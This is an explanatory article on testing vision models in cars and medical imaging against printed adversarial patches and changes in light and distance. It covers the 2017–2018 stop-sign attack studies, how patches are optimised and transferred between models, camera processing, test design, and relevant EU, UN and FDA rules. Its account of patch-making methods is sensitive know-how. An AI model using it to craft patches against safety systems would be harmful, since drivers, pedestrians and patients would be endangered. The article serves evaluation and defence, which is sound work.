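# Testing Vision Systems in Cars and Medicine Against Printed Adversarial Patches and Changes in Lighting and Distance

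## Adversarial patches, ordinary variation and the camera

Vision models turn camera images into labels and positions. Cars use them to find road signs, lane markings and pedestrians, and hospitals use them to look for disease in X-rays, scans and photographs of skin. Developers usually test these models on stored images that were not used in training. A high score is some evidence that a model will work, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the light, distance and camera are fixed in each stored image. On a road, the light changes as the sun sets, and the distance to a sign changes as the car moves. Someone may also stick an adversarial patch on the sign, which is a printed pattern computed to make the model err when the patch is in view.

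To test for these failures, researchers put an object in front of a camera, vary the conditions and count the errors. Interpreting that count requires knowing what kind of output the model gives, what happened to the light between the object and the model, and how many pixels the object covered in the image the model received.

### What the models put out

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. For a chest X-ray, it might return "pneumonia" with a score of 0.9, and for a photograph cropped to a road sign, it might return "stop". Something else has to find the sign first. A detector both locates the objects in an image and labels each one.

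*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of YOLO v2, a fast detector used in several early trials. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, a size, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. Software then discards low-scoring and duplicate boxes. Faster R-CNN, the other detector in those trials, first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. Both detectors count an object as detected only when a box's score passes an adjustable threshold. The default threshold for YOLO v2 is 25%, while the version of Faster R-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues ran used 80%. Some of the difference between two detectors' results on the same video may therefore come from the threshold alone.

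A classifier can go wrong only by giving the wrong label, but a detector can also miss an object (the aim of a hiding attack) or report one that is not there (the aim of an appearing attack). Road-sign recognition usually uses a detector to find the sign and a classifier to read it. It relies on camera images alone, so, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a sensor such as lidar cannot correct errors.

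### Patches, invisible changes and ordinary variation

Research on deliberately causing errors in vision models began with changes too small for people to see. An attacker slightly alters many pixels in an image file to change the classifier's label, producing what is called an adversarial example. This requires access to the data before it reaches the model, which in a car means control over the camera or its connection. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in the scene. The person placing it needs access only to the object, not to the image data.

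In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the same classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker's pattern did not depend on the banana or anything else in the scene. Brown and colleagues suggest that because a classifier must choose one label for a picture of several things, it learns to label the most conspicuous one, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the model than any real object. People can see the sticker too, but the paper notes that many systems run without a person checking every image, and that a person who does notice the patch may take it for art.

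Designers commonly optimise a patch over many simulated views, varying scale, rotation, brightness and other factors, so that it does not depend on any single view. This method, called expectation over transformation, dates back to Athalye and Sutskever's *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate patches, stresses that a printed patch is fixed once in place, while the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings keep changing. A fixed patch's operational envelope is the set of distances, angles and other conditions under which it works, and much of a physical test consists of mapping this envelope.

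The result also depends on how much the maker of the patch knew about the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but NIST says that testing under it shows how the system fares against the worst case. When the model is closed, a patch maker can work on an accessible substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope for model transfer, meaning that a patch made on one model also works on another. Brown and colleagues saw some transfer to a phone app that they had not designed their patch for, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

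Ordinary variation means changes in light, distance, angle and weather that nobody arranged to cause an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critique of the field, lists related problems found on the road: stop signs that blow over in the wind, junctions that should have a sign but don't, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. It argues that designers have to build a car that copes with missed signs anyway, and that a vandal has easier options than an adversarial sticker, such as putting a bag over the sign.

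A model that misses a bare sign at dusk will probably also miss it with a patch on, so attributing every miss to the patch would overstate the patch's effect. Testers can guard against this with a benign run, which uses the same conditions without the patch. The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the intended error occurs. The attack gain is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate in the matched benign runs. If a detector misses the patched sign in 70% of frames and the bare sign in 60%, the success rate is 70% and the gain is 10 percentage points.

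### From the printed sheet to the model

Printing is the first step that can alter a pattern. A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show, and it doesn't reproduce those exactly. The printed sheet itself can also affect detection. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) drove towards printed stop signs, and the detector picked up all of them, including the harmless ones, later than a real sign. The prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective than real signs.

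The camera records light reflected from the printed patch, so shadow, low sun and rain change that light before it reaches the lens. *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), describes the rest of the light's path, starting with the lens. The lens may have fixed or adjustable focus, and a pattern that is out of focus loses its fine detail first.

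The sensor behind the lens is a grid of light-sensitive elements that cannot distinguish colours by themselves, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. In the common Bayer mosaic, each two-by-two block has one red, one blue and two green filters. Automotive cameras often have other mosaics, such as one with a red filter and three clear ones, which records less about colour. Two colours that contrast strongly on the print may come out nearly alike on such a sensor. Fine regular patterns can also interfere with the sensor's grid and produce false bands called moiré, which harmed classification in one study that Kühr and colleagues review.

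Many sensors read their pixels line by line (a rolling shutter), which slants objects that move quickly across the view. Automotive sensors often merge several shots taken with different settings to capture a wider range of brightness, and a sign seen from a moving car shifts slightly between shots. Software also uses recent images to set the exposure for the next ones, so a bright sky can change how dark the patch appears in the image.

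The data then go to an image signal processor (ISP). The ISP uses neighbouring elements to estimate the colours that each element did not measure. This step, called demosaicing, can smear fine detail or add detail that was never there. The ISP usually also reduces the number of brightness levels, and it may correct colour and tone, remove noise, and crop, shrink or compress the image. Noise removal can erase part of a fine pattern. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that the steps in a hardware ISP are proprietary and that users do not know how they behave. A tester can therefore rarely calculate how a patch will look after processing and has to photograph it with the camera in question.

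*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) shows how much the camera matters. It kept the classifier the same and changed the image signal processor (ISP) or the optics. Computed image changes fooled the classifier in more than 90% of cases with the targeted camera but did not affect it with other cameras. The method was designed to produce this selectivity, so an ordinary patch may be less camera-specific. Still, trials with phone cameras, including several of the early ones, are weak evidence about the camera in a car.

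Image processing does not reliably remove adversarial patterns. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, cite evidence that rescaling, compression and a reduction in brightness levels remove small adversarial changes, but their own large, visible patterns survived such processing.

### How many pixels are left

Distance causes the most predictable loss. For a flat object that faces the camera,

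width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

A camera's focal length in pixels is the focal length of its lens divided by the width of one sensor element, so a 6 mm lens over elements 3 micrometres wide has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Such a camera might view a sign 0.75 m wide, about the size of the stop signs in the trials below, with a square patch covering a fifth of the sign's area. Approximating the sign as a square gives a patch √0.2, or about 0.45, times as wide as the sign.

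| Distance | Width of sign | Width of patch | Pixels on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | about 67 pixels | 4,500 |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | about 22 pixels | 500 |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | about 11 pixels | 125 |

The patch's width in pixels is inversely proportional to distance, and its pixel count to the square of distance, so at 60 m it has one thirty-sixth of the pixels it had at 10 m. At 60 m it is eleven pixels wide, which is too few to carry fine detail however sharply it was printed. Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera also halves its width in the image. These figures count pixels at the sensor. If the ISP halves the image's width and height before the detector gets it, a patch facing the camera at 60 m is between five and six pixels wide.

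Distance removes detail from the sign as well as the patch, so its effect is hard to predict. The sign's shape, main colour and lettering are coarse features that stay visible after a fine pattern has blurred. The 2018 attacks by Eykholt and colleagues failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only those features clear. But detectors also miss small, unaltered signs. Sign datasets do contain very small examples; images in the German classification set listed by Pavlitska and colleagues range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels.

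### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Jiajun Lu's group at the University of Illinois and Kevin Eykholt's group, which spanned several American universities, argued over whether changing distance protects a car.

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues tested pixel-level changes spread over whole pictures of stop signs, rather than patches. They printed altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. With one kind of change, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 m, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack's effect shrank from 36 percentage points to 1. They also drove a car past larger prints. The altered signs rarely caused an error, though one was identified as a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that a car moves quickly through the distance at which a pattern works, and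 that a majority vote over its frames would still find the sign.

The numbers support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. If a sign filled the width of its A4 sheet, 1.5 m corresponds to roughly 5 m from a full-size sign, which is still close. YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, so an attack could cause few additional misses. One kind of change, computed against a sign classifier, was as effective at 1.5 m as at 0.5 m. YOLO detected 47% of the altered prints and 67% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 m, compared with 7% and 30% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attributed this to a coarser pattern that stayed visible from farther away. Some patterns had failed at a distance, but nobody in this exchange had yet tried one designed to keep working there.

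OpenAI replied within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that an ordinary adversarial image fails under a zoom of as little as 1.002, but presented images that kept fooling a classifier across many scales and rotations. This answered the objection about scale in principle, though the demonstration used a picture of a cat and did not test a detector.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. One classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases. A second classifier, tested with stickers made for it, gave the intended wrong answer in 80% of cases. In videos filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove past at up to 20 mph,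 the stickers produced the intended error in 84.8% and 87.5% of sampled frames, respectively. The researchers counted an image only if the classifier had labelled the clean sign correctly from the same position, so ordinary failures were not counted as successful attacks. But they cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the average rates were 70% and 60%.

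In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on pictures and videos from Eykholt's group. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as plain ones. The researchers argued that the classifier's tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and slant because every sign ends up the same size and shape. A detector has to find its own box, which is never exact, so the pattern lands in a different place in it each time. Lu and colleagues left open whether detectors could be fooled, but said nobody had yet shown it. This is a good argument against treating the classifier result as a result about cars. It is less informative about what stickers made for a detector could do, since Eykholt's group had made these for classifiers.

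By the end of December both groups had fooled a detector. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported a small set of results from a real stop sign with new stickers, recorded in some phone pictures and a short video. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), a plain account of the same work, said that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away. Lu's group printed three patterns, all of which worked when a computer pasted them into video. Two of the printed signs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, with the most extreme pattern, did better, though Lu and colleagues said that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped. The sceptics now accepted that a detector could be fooled, though it took a large and obvious change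 to the sign. Brown and colleagues published their patch in the same month, but they had tested it only on classifiers, mostly by pasting it into stored images.

Eykholt and colleagues replied more fully in 2018. They filmed one stop sign covered by a full-size printed poster and another with stickers on it, and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign. They had made both patterns for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN rows measure how well the patterns transfer to a different model.

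| Detector and pattern | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 202 of 236 frames (86%) | 156 of 215 (73%) |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 189 of 220 (86%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 146 of 248 (59%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

They also tried an appearing attack, filming stickers on a wall and a cupboard from within 10 feet. YOLO reported stop signs that were not there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called this result preliminary.

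These counts show that a printed pattern can defeat a detector that has to find the sign for itself, which answers the objection about boxes. They are much weaker evidence on the original question about distance, because filming began only 30 feet (9 m) from the sign. Through the 2,000-pixel camera of the earlier example, the sign would already be about 164 pixels wide at that distance, larger than in any row of that table, and a car at 20 mph covers 30 feet in about a second. Eykholt and colleagues also give no matching count for a bare sign, so the figures are success rates and don't show how many more misses the pattern caused, although a detector would probably miss few bare signs at such close range.

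They also acknowledge that they tested a detector on its own, whereas a car adds processing before and after the detector and would generally act on a majority of frames. A wrong output from one model becomes a system-level failure only when the whole system acts wrongly or displays something wrong. Later trials on commercial cars examined deployment transfer, which is whether a result on a detector alone also holds for the complete system in ordinary use.

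## Deciding what the test must show

Testing whether a detector misses a sign on video may reveal little about whether a car would drive through a junction, and vice versa. The people commissioning a test therefore need to write down, before printing a patch or booking a track, which system they are testing, which error counts, what the attacker can know and do, which conditions the result should cover, and what score counts as a pass. These choices determine the equipment, the number of runs and the comparisons.

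### The system and the error

In a car, the system under test may be one model, the whole perception software or the complete vehicle. Testing one model is cheap and yields results on thousands of frames, but it leaves out the other parts of the system that might catch an error or make it worse. Perception software usually also tracks objects from frame to frame, and it may combine the camera with radar, lidar or a map. A complete vehicle adds planning, braking and a driver. In medicine, the smallest system is an image classifier and the largest is the clinical workflow, in which a doctor sees the model's output and decides what to do next.

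The error has to be one that matters for that system. Missing a stop sign in a single frame is rarely dangerous, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Missing it until the car can no longer stop is dangerous, so the test needs a deadline. A simple formula gives one:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car needs about 39 m to stop: 7 m before the brakes act and 32 m afterwards. At 30 km/h it needs about 16 m. Through the 2,000-pixel camera of the earlier example, a sign 0.75 m wide covers about 38 pixels at 39 m and about 95 pixels at 16 m, so the speed chosen for the test determines how small a sign the detector must find. At 20 mph the car needs about 18 m. Eykholt and colleagues filmed every frame of their 2018 detector trial from 9 m or less, which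 is too close for a gentle stop at that speed.

Medical errors also differ in their consequences. If a model calls a melanoma harmless, treatment may come late, while the opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so a tester who cares mainly about missed cancers should count those separately.

### The attacker, the conditions and the pass mark

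Testers should describe the assumed attacker as specifically as they describe the system. The white-box, grey-box and black-box categories cover what the attacker knows, but the description should also cover physical access. Anyone can reach a road sign, and a patient who photographs their own skin controls what the camera sees, but interfering with a hospital scan usually takes access to the scanner room or the image files. The description should also state how many attempts the attacker gets, because someone who can try twenty patches on a parked car of the same model and keep the best one is far more dangerous than someone who gets only one attempt.

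One patch that works under the stated conditions proves that the system is vulnerable under them. If none of the patches works, the result applies only to those the team tried, and a more skilled team might have found a better one. No trial can therefore support the broad claim that a detector "resists adversarial patches", but a trial can test a narrower claim about ten named patches made with a stated level of access and effort.

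The test conditions usually come from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a manufacturer says its system is meant to work. If that domain includes rain and darkness, a trial on a dry afternoon covers only a small part of it. Tests outside the domain can still be useful, since drivers may use a system where they shouldn't, but a failure there does not contradict the manufacturer's claim. The report should present those runs separately.

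Testers need to set the pass mark before they collect data. In the outdoor sticker video of 2018, YOLO v2 found the sign in 84 of 230 frames. It would fail a rule that requires detection in most frames but pass one that requires detection in any ten. Both rules are defensible, so a tester who picks one after watching the video can choose the verdict. A tester can also influence the verdict by deciding afterward which runs to discard, for instance because the driver braked early or glare blinded the camera. Writing down and dating all these rules beforehand takes almost no effort.

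### Three questions that need different tests

People who ask whether a vision system is "robust" may want to know whether ordinary variation alone makes it fail, whether a patch causes more failures, or whether a failure changes what the vehicle or clinician does.

To measure the effect of ordinary variation, the tester leaves out the patch and changes the light, distance, angle or weather. Official night-time braking tests do this. Such tests don't need a threat model because there is no attacker, but the test conditions must represent those the system will meet in use.

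Measuring the effect of a patch requires matched benign runs as well as patch runs. Suppose a detector misses the bare sign in 2% of daytime runs and 30% of dusk runs, and misses the sign with a patch in 40% and 33%. The attack gain is 38 percentage points by day but only 3 at dusk, a difference hidden by the similar attack success rates. This detector has a security problem by day and a separate problem with low light, since it often misses the sign at dusk even without a patch.

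A test that limited only the attack gain would pass a detector that already misses most signs without a patch, as YOLO did with Lu and colleagues' prints at 1.5 m. The pass criterion therefore also needs to limit failures in the benign runs.

Whether the failure matters in practice depends on the complete system. A car may stop at a junction even though its detector missed the sign, because a map records the sign or because the driver brakes. It may also brake hard for a sign that the detector reported for only a few frames. The tester has to record what the car did and why, since a car that stopped only because of its map might not stop where the sign is new.

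In a clinic, the equivalent test shows clinicians the model's output and compares their decisions when the model is right with their decisions when it is wrong. Running the model in silent mode, on real cases but with its output hidden from clinicians, can measure how often it errs on the hospital's own images. It cannot measure how those errors affect clinicians' decisions, because clinicians have no chance to be misled by them or to catch them.

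### A complete claim for a stop-sign detector

A test claim for a stop-sign detector might read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

> Detector version 1.0, running with the production camera, image signal processor and default threshold, finds a standard stop sign in three consecutive frames before the car comes within 40 m of it. The claim covers daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 50 km/h. The detector fails to meet the 40 m limit in at most 2% of benign runs. With each of ten patches, which a test team made with full knowledge of the detector, the failure rate is at most 5 percentage points higher than in matched benign runs.

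The claim determines what equipment the tester needs, what to count and what result means the detector has failed, but it doesn't cover whether the car stops. Changing any one part of the claim produces a different test.

| Element | Change | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete car instead of the detector | The tester counts failures to stop and logs the driver's actions and the car's driving mode |
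| Error | Reporting a sign that is not there | Benign runs use the same scene with no sign and no patch, and needless braking becomes the main concern |
| Attacker | No access to the detector | The team makes its patches on a surrogate model, so a pass may only mean that they transferred badly |
| Conditions | Night instead of day | Headlights now light the sign and the patch, so both the benign runs and the patch runs have to be repeated |
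| Speed | Up to 30 km/h | The deadline moves from 40 m to about 16 m, where the sign is more than twice as wide in the image |
| Pass criterion | The average over ten patches instead of each patch | One strong patch can hide among nine weak ones |

The last row is easy to overlook. If nine patches add nothing and one adds 50 percentage points, the average gain is 5 points and the detector passes, although an attacker would use the patch that works. Judging each patch separately avoids this but takes many more runs. With 20 runs per patch, one extra miss adds 5 points, so a single unlucky run could use up the whole allowance. With 100 runs per patch, the allowance is five extra misses, but the team has to make 1,000 patch runs as well as the benign ones. A commissioner who can't arrange that many runs should test fewer patches or accept a looser limit, and state the choice in the claim.

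How much a pass shows also depends on which attacker the test assumes. For a safety decision, the white-box version is usually the better place to start, since a patch made on a surrogate can fail simply because the team chose the wrong surrogate. A manufacturer may still prefer the surrogate version because it looks more realistic, and most vandals will not have the detector's files.

### The painted wall

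A widely watched video shows the problem with describing a system incompletely. On 15 March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, released *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* In it, he drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. NDTV reported that Rober said he had set the car to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, at 40 mph. The car went through the wall and hit a child-sized mannequin behind it. InsideEVs reported that a Lexus with lidar stopped in front of the wall, and that both cars had earlier stopped for a dummy child that appeared in front of them. Futurism wrote that the Tesla also failed in simulated rain and fog.

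Critics soon disputed which system Rober had tested. The Express Tribune quoted one who wrote that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced software, "was never engaged" and who also complained that "nothing was on when he crashed".

The complaint about Full Self-Driving is valid but limited. Rober said he was using Autopilot, which ZME Science describes as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver has to stay engaged at all times. The crash is therefore not direct evidence about Full Self-Driving, although ZME Science points out that Full Self-Driving relies on the same camera-based approach and might have done no better. The video's title encouraged the confusion by referring to a "self driving car."

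If nothing was on, the objection is more serious, because the footage would then mainly show a person driving into a wall. The test must show whether driver assistance was active while there was still time to stop. Its state at impact doesn't establish this, because the driver may have taken over or the system may have handed back control before the crash. A log of the driving mode, speed, warnings, steering and pedal inputs, starting before the wall came into view, would have settled the question within minutes. The record should also include the camera hardware, the software version, since manufacturers change a car's behaviour through updates, and the settings of any automatic emergency braking that works independently of Autopilot.

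Even with a perfect log, the video could not have isolated the effect of the painting. That would take runs at a plain foam wall of the same size, because a car that also drives through the plain wall has a weakness that does not depend on the painting. The comparison with the Lexus does not isolate the effect of lidar either, since the two cars also differ in make and software. The painting imitated the road and could fool a person, at least from some distance, so it was not an adversarial patch. If the driving mode were established, the video would be reasonable evidence that one camera-based system can miss a solid obstacle, but it would not show how often the system fails or how much the painting increases failures.

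### What European law requires

No law, standard or guidance document described below specifies a physical patch test with a set pattern, distance and pass mark. The EU's AI Act and UN Regulation 155 are binding where they apply, but ISO standards, the NIST taxonomy and FDA guidance are not binding in themselves.

Article 15 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, covers ordinary errors and deliberate manipulation in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup systems as one solution. A detector that fails at dusk comes under this paragraph. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs. The attacks that providers must address "where appropriate" include "inputs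 designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits a printed patch.

Article 15 does not specify how resilient a system must be. It requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but not an attack success rate, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help those who write the missing standards. It makes the same distinction between adversarial robustness and non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns changes in the data that a model receives.

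Article 15 applies to cars only indirectly. The laws on vehicle type approval, the process by which authorities clear a model for sale, are among the product laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, systems covered by these laws are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act. Article 109 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts later rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Carmakers may therefore later have to meet vehicle rules that draw on Article 15.

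Medical devices are listed in Section A of the same annex, so the Act applies to them directly. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment. The amending law postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and employment, start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

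Two provisions could weaken Article 15 for medical imaging. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for those products. The second provision is a grace period, which the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A manufacturer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys an imaging model in 2029 may therefore get one that never had to meet Article 15, so it should ask the seller for test results instead of relying on the date.

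### Vehicle rules and standards

The main binding rule on attacks against cars is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025 text, Official Journal of the European Union). Countries that apply it, which include the EU's members but not the United States, approve a vehicle type only if it meets the regulation's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of those protections before approval. The approval authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the assessment rated high.

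Whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign is debatable. The text defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker touches no part of the car. But the sticker works through the car's camera and software, the listed threats include interference with sensors, and the assessment also has to cover "any other relevant risk". The more natural reading is probably that a manufacturer of a camera-guided car should at least consider patches. If the manufacturer rates patches as a high risk, it needs protections and tests, and the authority is likely to look at both. If it rates them as a low risk, the car could win approval without being tested against a printed patch.

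Fully automated vehicles will also have to meet a newer UN regulation, number 185, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. Manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, using simulation, track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative said in March that the draft relied more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to minutes on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore has to write much of its own test claim and persuade the authority that the claim is good enough.

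The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, including how to analyse threats and rate how feasible an attack is. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles in the UK, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to the standard. Following the standard is thus a sensible way to prepare for approval, but the regulation does not require it and mentions the standard only as an example of what an authority's staff should know.

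ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera that cannot make out a sign against low sun. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats, so the same missed sign may fall under ISO 21448 if the sun caused it and under ISO/SAE 21434 if a patch did. Matched benign runs let a manufacturer tell which team should deal with it. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally, including errors that come from a model's training. All three documents set out engineering processes, but testers still have to write their own procedure for a particular patch trial.

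NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides a shared vocabulary but sets no requirements. It is most useful for describing the attacker in a test claim, where terms such as "white-box" let readers compare trials.

### FDA guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including imaging software. Its most relevant document on AI is the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. The draft lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to cause a wrong classification, among the threats specific to AI. Its cover text marks it as non-binding and not for implementation, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda.

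The FDA does have binding powers over cybersecurity. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show that they have processes for keeping those devices secure. To show this, the agency's separate cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and security tests, including attempts to break in. These recommendations grew out of concern about networks and software, and a manufacturer could follow them closely without putting a misleading object in front of a camera.

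A test result may no longer hold after the manufacturer changes the model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but non-binding, covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI model and how it will check them. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The model in a clinic may then differ from the one in the trial, even though the product name is the same. A hospital that commissions a test should record the model version and ask which planned changes would require a repeat.

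## Choosing between image edits, simulation and physical trials

Most teams cannot do all 1,000 patch runs from the stop-sign example on a track, so they first use cheaper methods to decide which patches to print and which distances and angles to test. In order of increasing cost and realism, they can paste the patch into stored images, put it in a driving simulator, add it to a 3D reconstruction of a real place, photograph a printed copy, or place the printed copy in front of a small vehicle. Trials with full-size vehicles come last.

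Image edits and simulation usually overstate how well a patch will work once printed, but in some of the trials below the printed patch worked better than the pasted one. A team can use these methods to pick promising patches, but shouldn't declare a system safe just because a patch failed in an edited image or a simulation.

### Pasting patches into stored images

Pasting a patch into an existing image gives the tester complete control, because the images with and without the patch are otherwise identical. But this method leaves out the effects of printing the patch and photographing it in the scene.

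The quickest image-edit test uses patches that somebody else has already made. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) applied ten such patches to 5,000 photographs each and ran 127 classifiers on the results. They had made the patches on three older classifiers, so for almost all the others they were testing whether the patches transferred between models. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes almost never gave the patch's intended label, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary classifiers. A tester who counted only the intended labels would have missed this drop. Pintor and colleagues also pasted random patterns as a control, and they describe the procedure as a quick, approximate first step.

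A pasted patch often has the wrong brightness and angle for its surroundings. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) corrected both on 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. They used key points on each sign's outline to tilt and stretch the patch to match. They then adjusted the patch's brightness and contrast by comparing the sign's dark and light tones with those of a clean reference picture. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a patch, and measured how much the computed patch differed from the real one in position and colour.

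The team tested three detectors with full knowledge of each, using one patch per kind of sign. With the smallest of three patch sizes, the share of signs that the detectors missed or misread rose by 11 to 18 percentage points. The team compared this with a method common in earlier work, which pastes the patch onto a clean drawing of a sign and places the drawing over varied backgrounds. The table gives the attack success rate, counting only signs that the detector recognised without a patch. Its figures come from a simpler version of the benchmark, which sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size.

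| Detector | Smallest patch, drawn sign | Smallest patch, real sign | Largest patch, drawn sign | Largest patch, real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on patched images | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

The tests on drawings overstated the attack's success for every detector and patch size. This was not simply because drawings are harder to detect, since the detectors missed signs without patches about equally often in both tests (19.8% of drawings and 20.2% of real signs for ordinary Faster R-CNN). The kinds of sign also ranked differently in the two tests, so a tester can't correct the figures from drawings by subtracting a fixed amount. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Without the brightness correction, the attack's success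 rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. The figures support this for the smallest patch, but the largest still worked on more than 80% of real signs unless the detector had special training. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the smallest patch: misses in the 11-group version rose by 8 to 12 points according to the text, but by 23 to 32 according to the table. The check on 44 pairs compared only appearance, so it does not show that a detector reacts the same way to computed and printed patches.

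A simulator is worth the effort once a patch causes clearly more failures than both the bare sign and a random pattern of the same size, in images that were not used to make the patch. If no patch does this, the team should first try to make stronger ones.

### Driving simulators

A simulator lets the tester move the sun, change the weather and repeat an approach exactly. It can also run a whole driving system, so that a wrong output changes the car's path and therefore the next image. But the streets are hand-built models, and the virtual camera may omit much of the processing that a real camera applies.

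Exact repetition matters because each team filmed from different distances and in different light, which makes most published trials hard to compare. For *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) placed 23 published attacks in identical scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. The main datasets had 7,200 images per attack, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, eight directions, two camera elevations, five distances and three locations. Clean objects and objects covered in random noise served as controls.

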